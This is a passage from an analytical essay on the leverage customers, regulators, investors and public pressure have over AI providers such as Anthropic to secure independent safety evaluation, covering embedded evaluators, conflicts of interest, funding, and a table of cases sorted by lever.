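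The accord can't have been enough by itself. OpenAI signed it too but had yet to present a plan for embedded evaluators when Anthropic made its announcement, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Anthropic and METR had also worked together for a year, which must have made it easier to agree on terms. The timing would also have suited Anthropic, which published its prospectus eleven days later, because a public quarrel with safety evaluators would have looked bad to investors.

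The reported negotiations were between the companies and the evaluators, and the visible pressure came from researchers, politicians and the press. Business customers may also have played some part, since they bring in most of Anthropic's revenue and a respected evaluator is a good selling point, but any pressure from big customers was private.

Customers' interests are easier to see in another Anthropic partnership. In September, Anthropic chose Accenture, a consultancy that helps businesses and governments deploy AI, as an embedded evaluator. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it values Accenture's knowledge of how enterprises use AI. Accenture's evaluators may therefore ask questions closer to a deployer's. But their employer earns money when businesses adopt AI, which could make it harder for them to report bad news about a leading model.

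Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. Anthropic's share is at least $200 million a year, or about 0.6% of its revenue in the year to September 2026. The cost of a single audit seems a weak reason to refuse one when compared with that spending.

Funding is a more serious problem. METR takes no money from AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware, though it has accepted computing credits from them. Anthropic will in effect pay Accenture's evaluators, though it says pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Deployers could contribute to such a pool. If the roughly 1,900 customers that spend at least $1 million a year with Anthropic each contributed $5,000 a year, the fund would receive about $9.5 million annually. By Brundage and colleagues' rough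 estimates, that would cover an audit at the third of their levels. Contributors could reasonably expect a say in what the auditors examined.

Anthropic's executives compare embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks, but the evaluators are less independent. A bank can't choose or dismiss its examiner, whereas Anthropic chose METR and grants its access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators with such privileged access know "that it comes at a cost". METR and Redwood's worries about their report on OpenAI suggest she is right.

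### The cases by lever

The cases below are sorted by the means of pressure. The ownership and banking examples come from the earlier discussions of market data and cloud audits.

| Lever | Who used it, and what they wanted | Threat or incentive | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | The Pentagon, to remove limits on the use of Claude | Loss of military contracts | Anthropic kept the limits |
| Regulation | The Pentagon, for the same purpose | Exclusion from its contractors' military work | Anthropic still kept the limits, and contractors bore some of the cost |
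| Regulation | European bank supervisors, for audit rights over cloud services | Action against banks that signed without them | Yearly pooled audits |
| Ownership | ASML, for a voice at Mistral | An investment of €1.3 billion | A seat on an advisory committee, with no guarantee of safety documentation |
| Public pressure | Hugging Face, for details of the attack | Publicity | A public report and an outside investigation |
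| Public and political pressure | Researchers and the White House, for independent evaluation | Embarrassment; the accord has no legal force | METR's access at Anthropic; OpenAI slower to follow |

Public pressure has the best record of influencing AI providers, but it gets results on the issues that worry the public, which in 2026 were rogue agents and biological weapons. A company that wants to know when a provider changed a filter is unlikely to attract similar support, such as a letter signed by 200 researchers.

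The purchase row has only one case, the Pentagon's, and it is unusual. Newspapers report disputes that end in court but not a bank obtaining a test report under a non-disclosure agreement, so the Pentagon's failure is weak evidence of how often private customers succeed. It does show that a customer with leverage may want something quite different from safety evidence.

Customers could also follow up on objections that outside evaluators have made public. When METR publicly objects to a redaction, a customer whose contract is up for renewal can ask Anthropic about that passage and offer to read it in confidence. The customer doesn't need a safety team to work out what to ask, and Anthropic can't easily call the question unreasonable when an evaluator it chose has already raised it.
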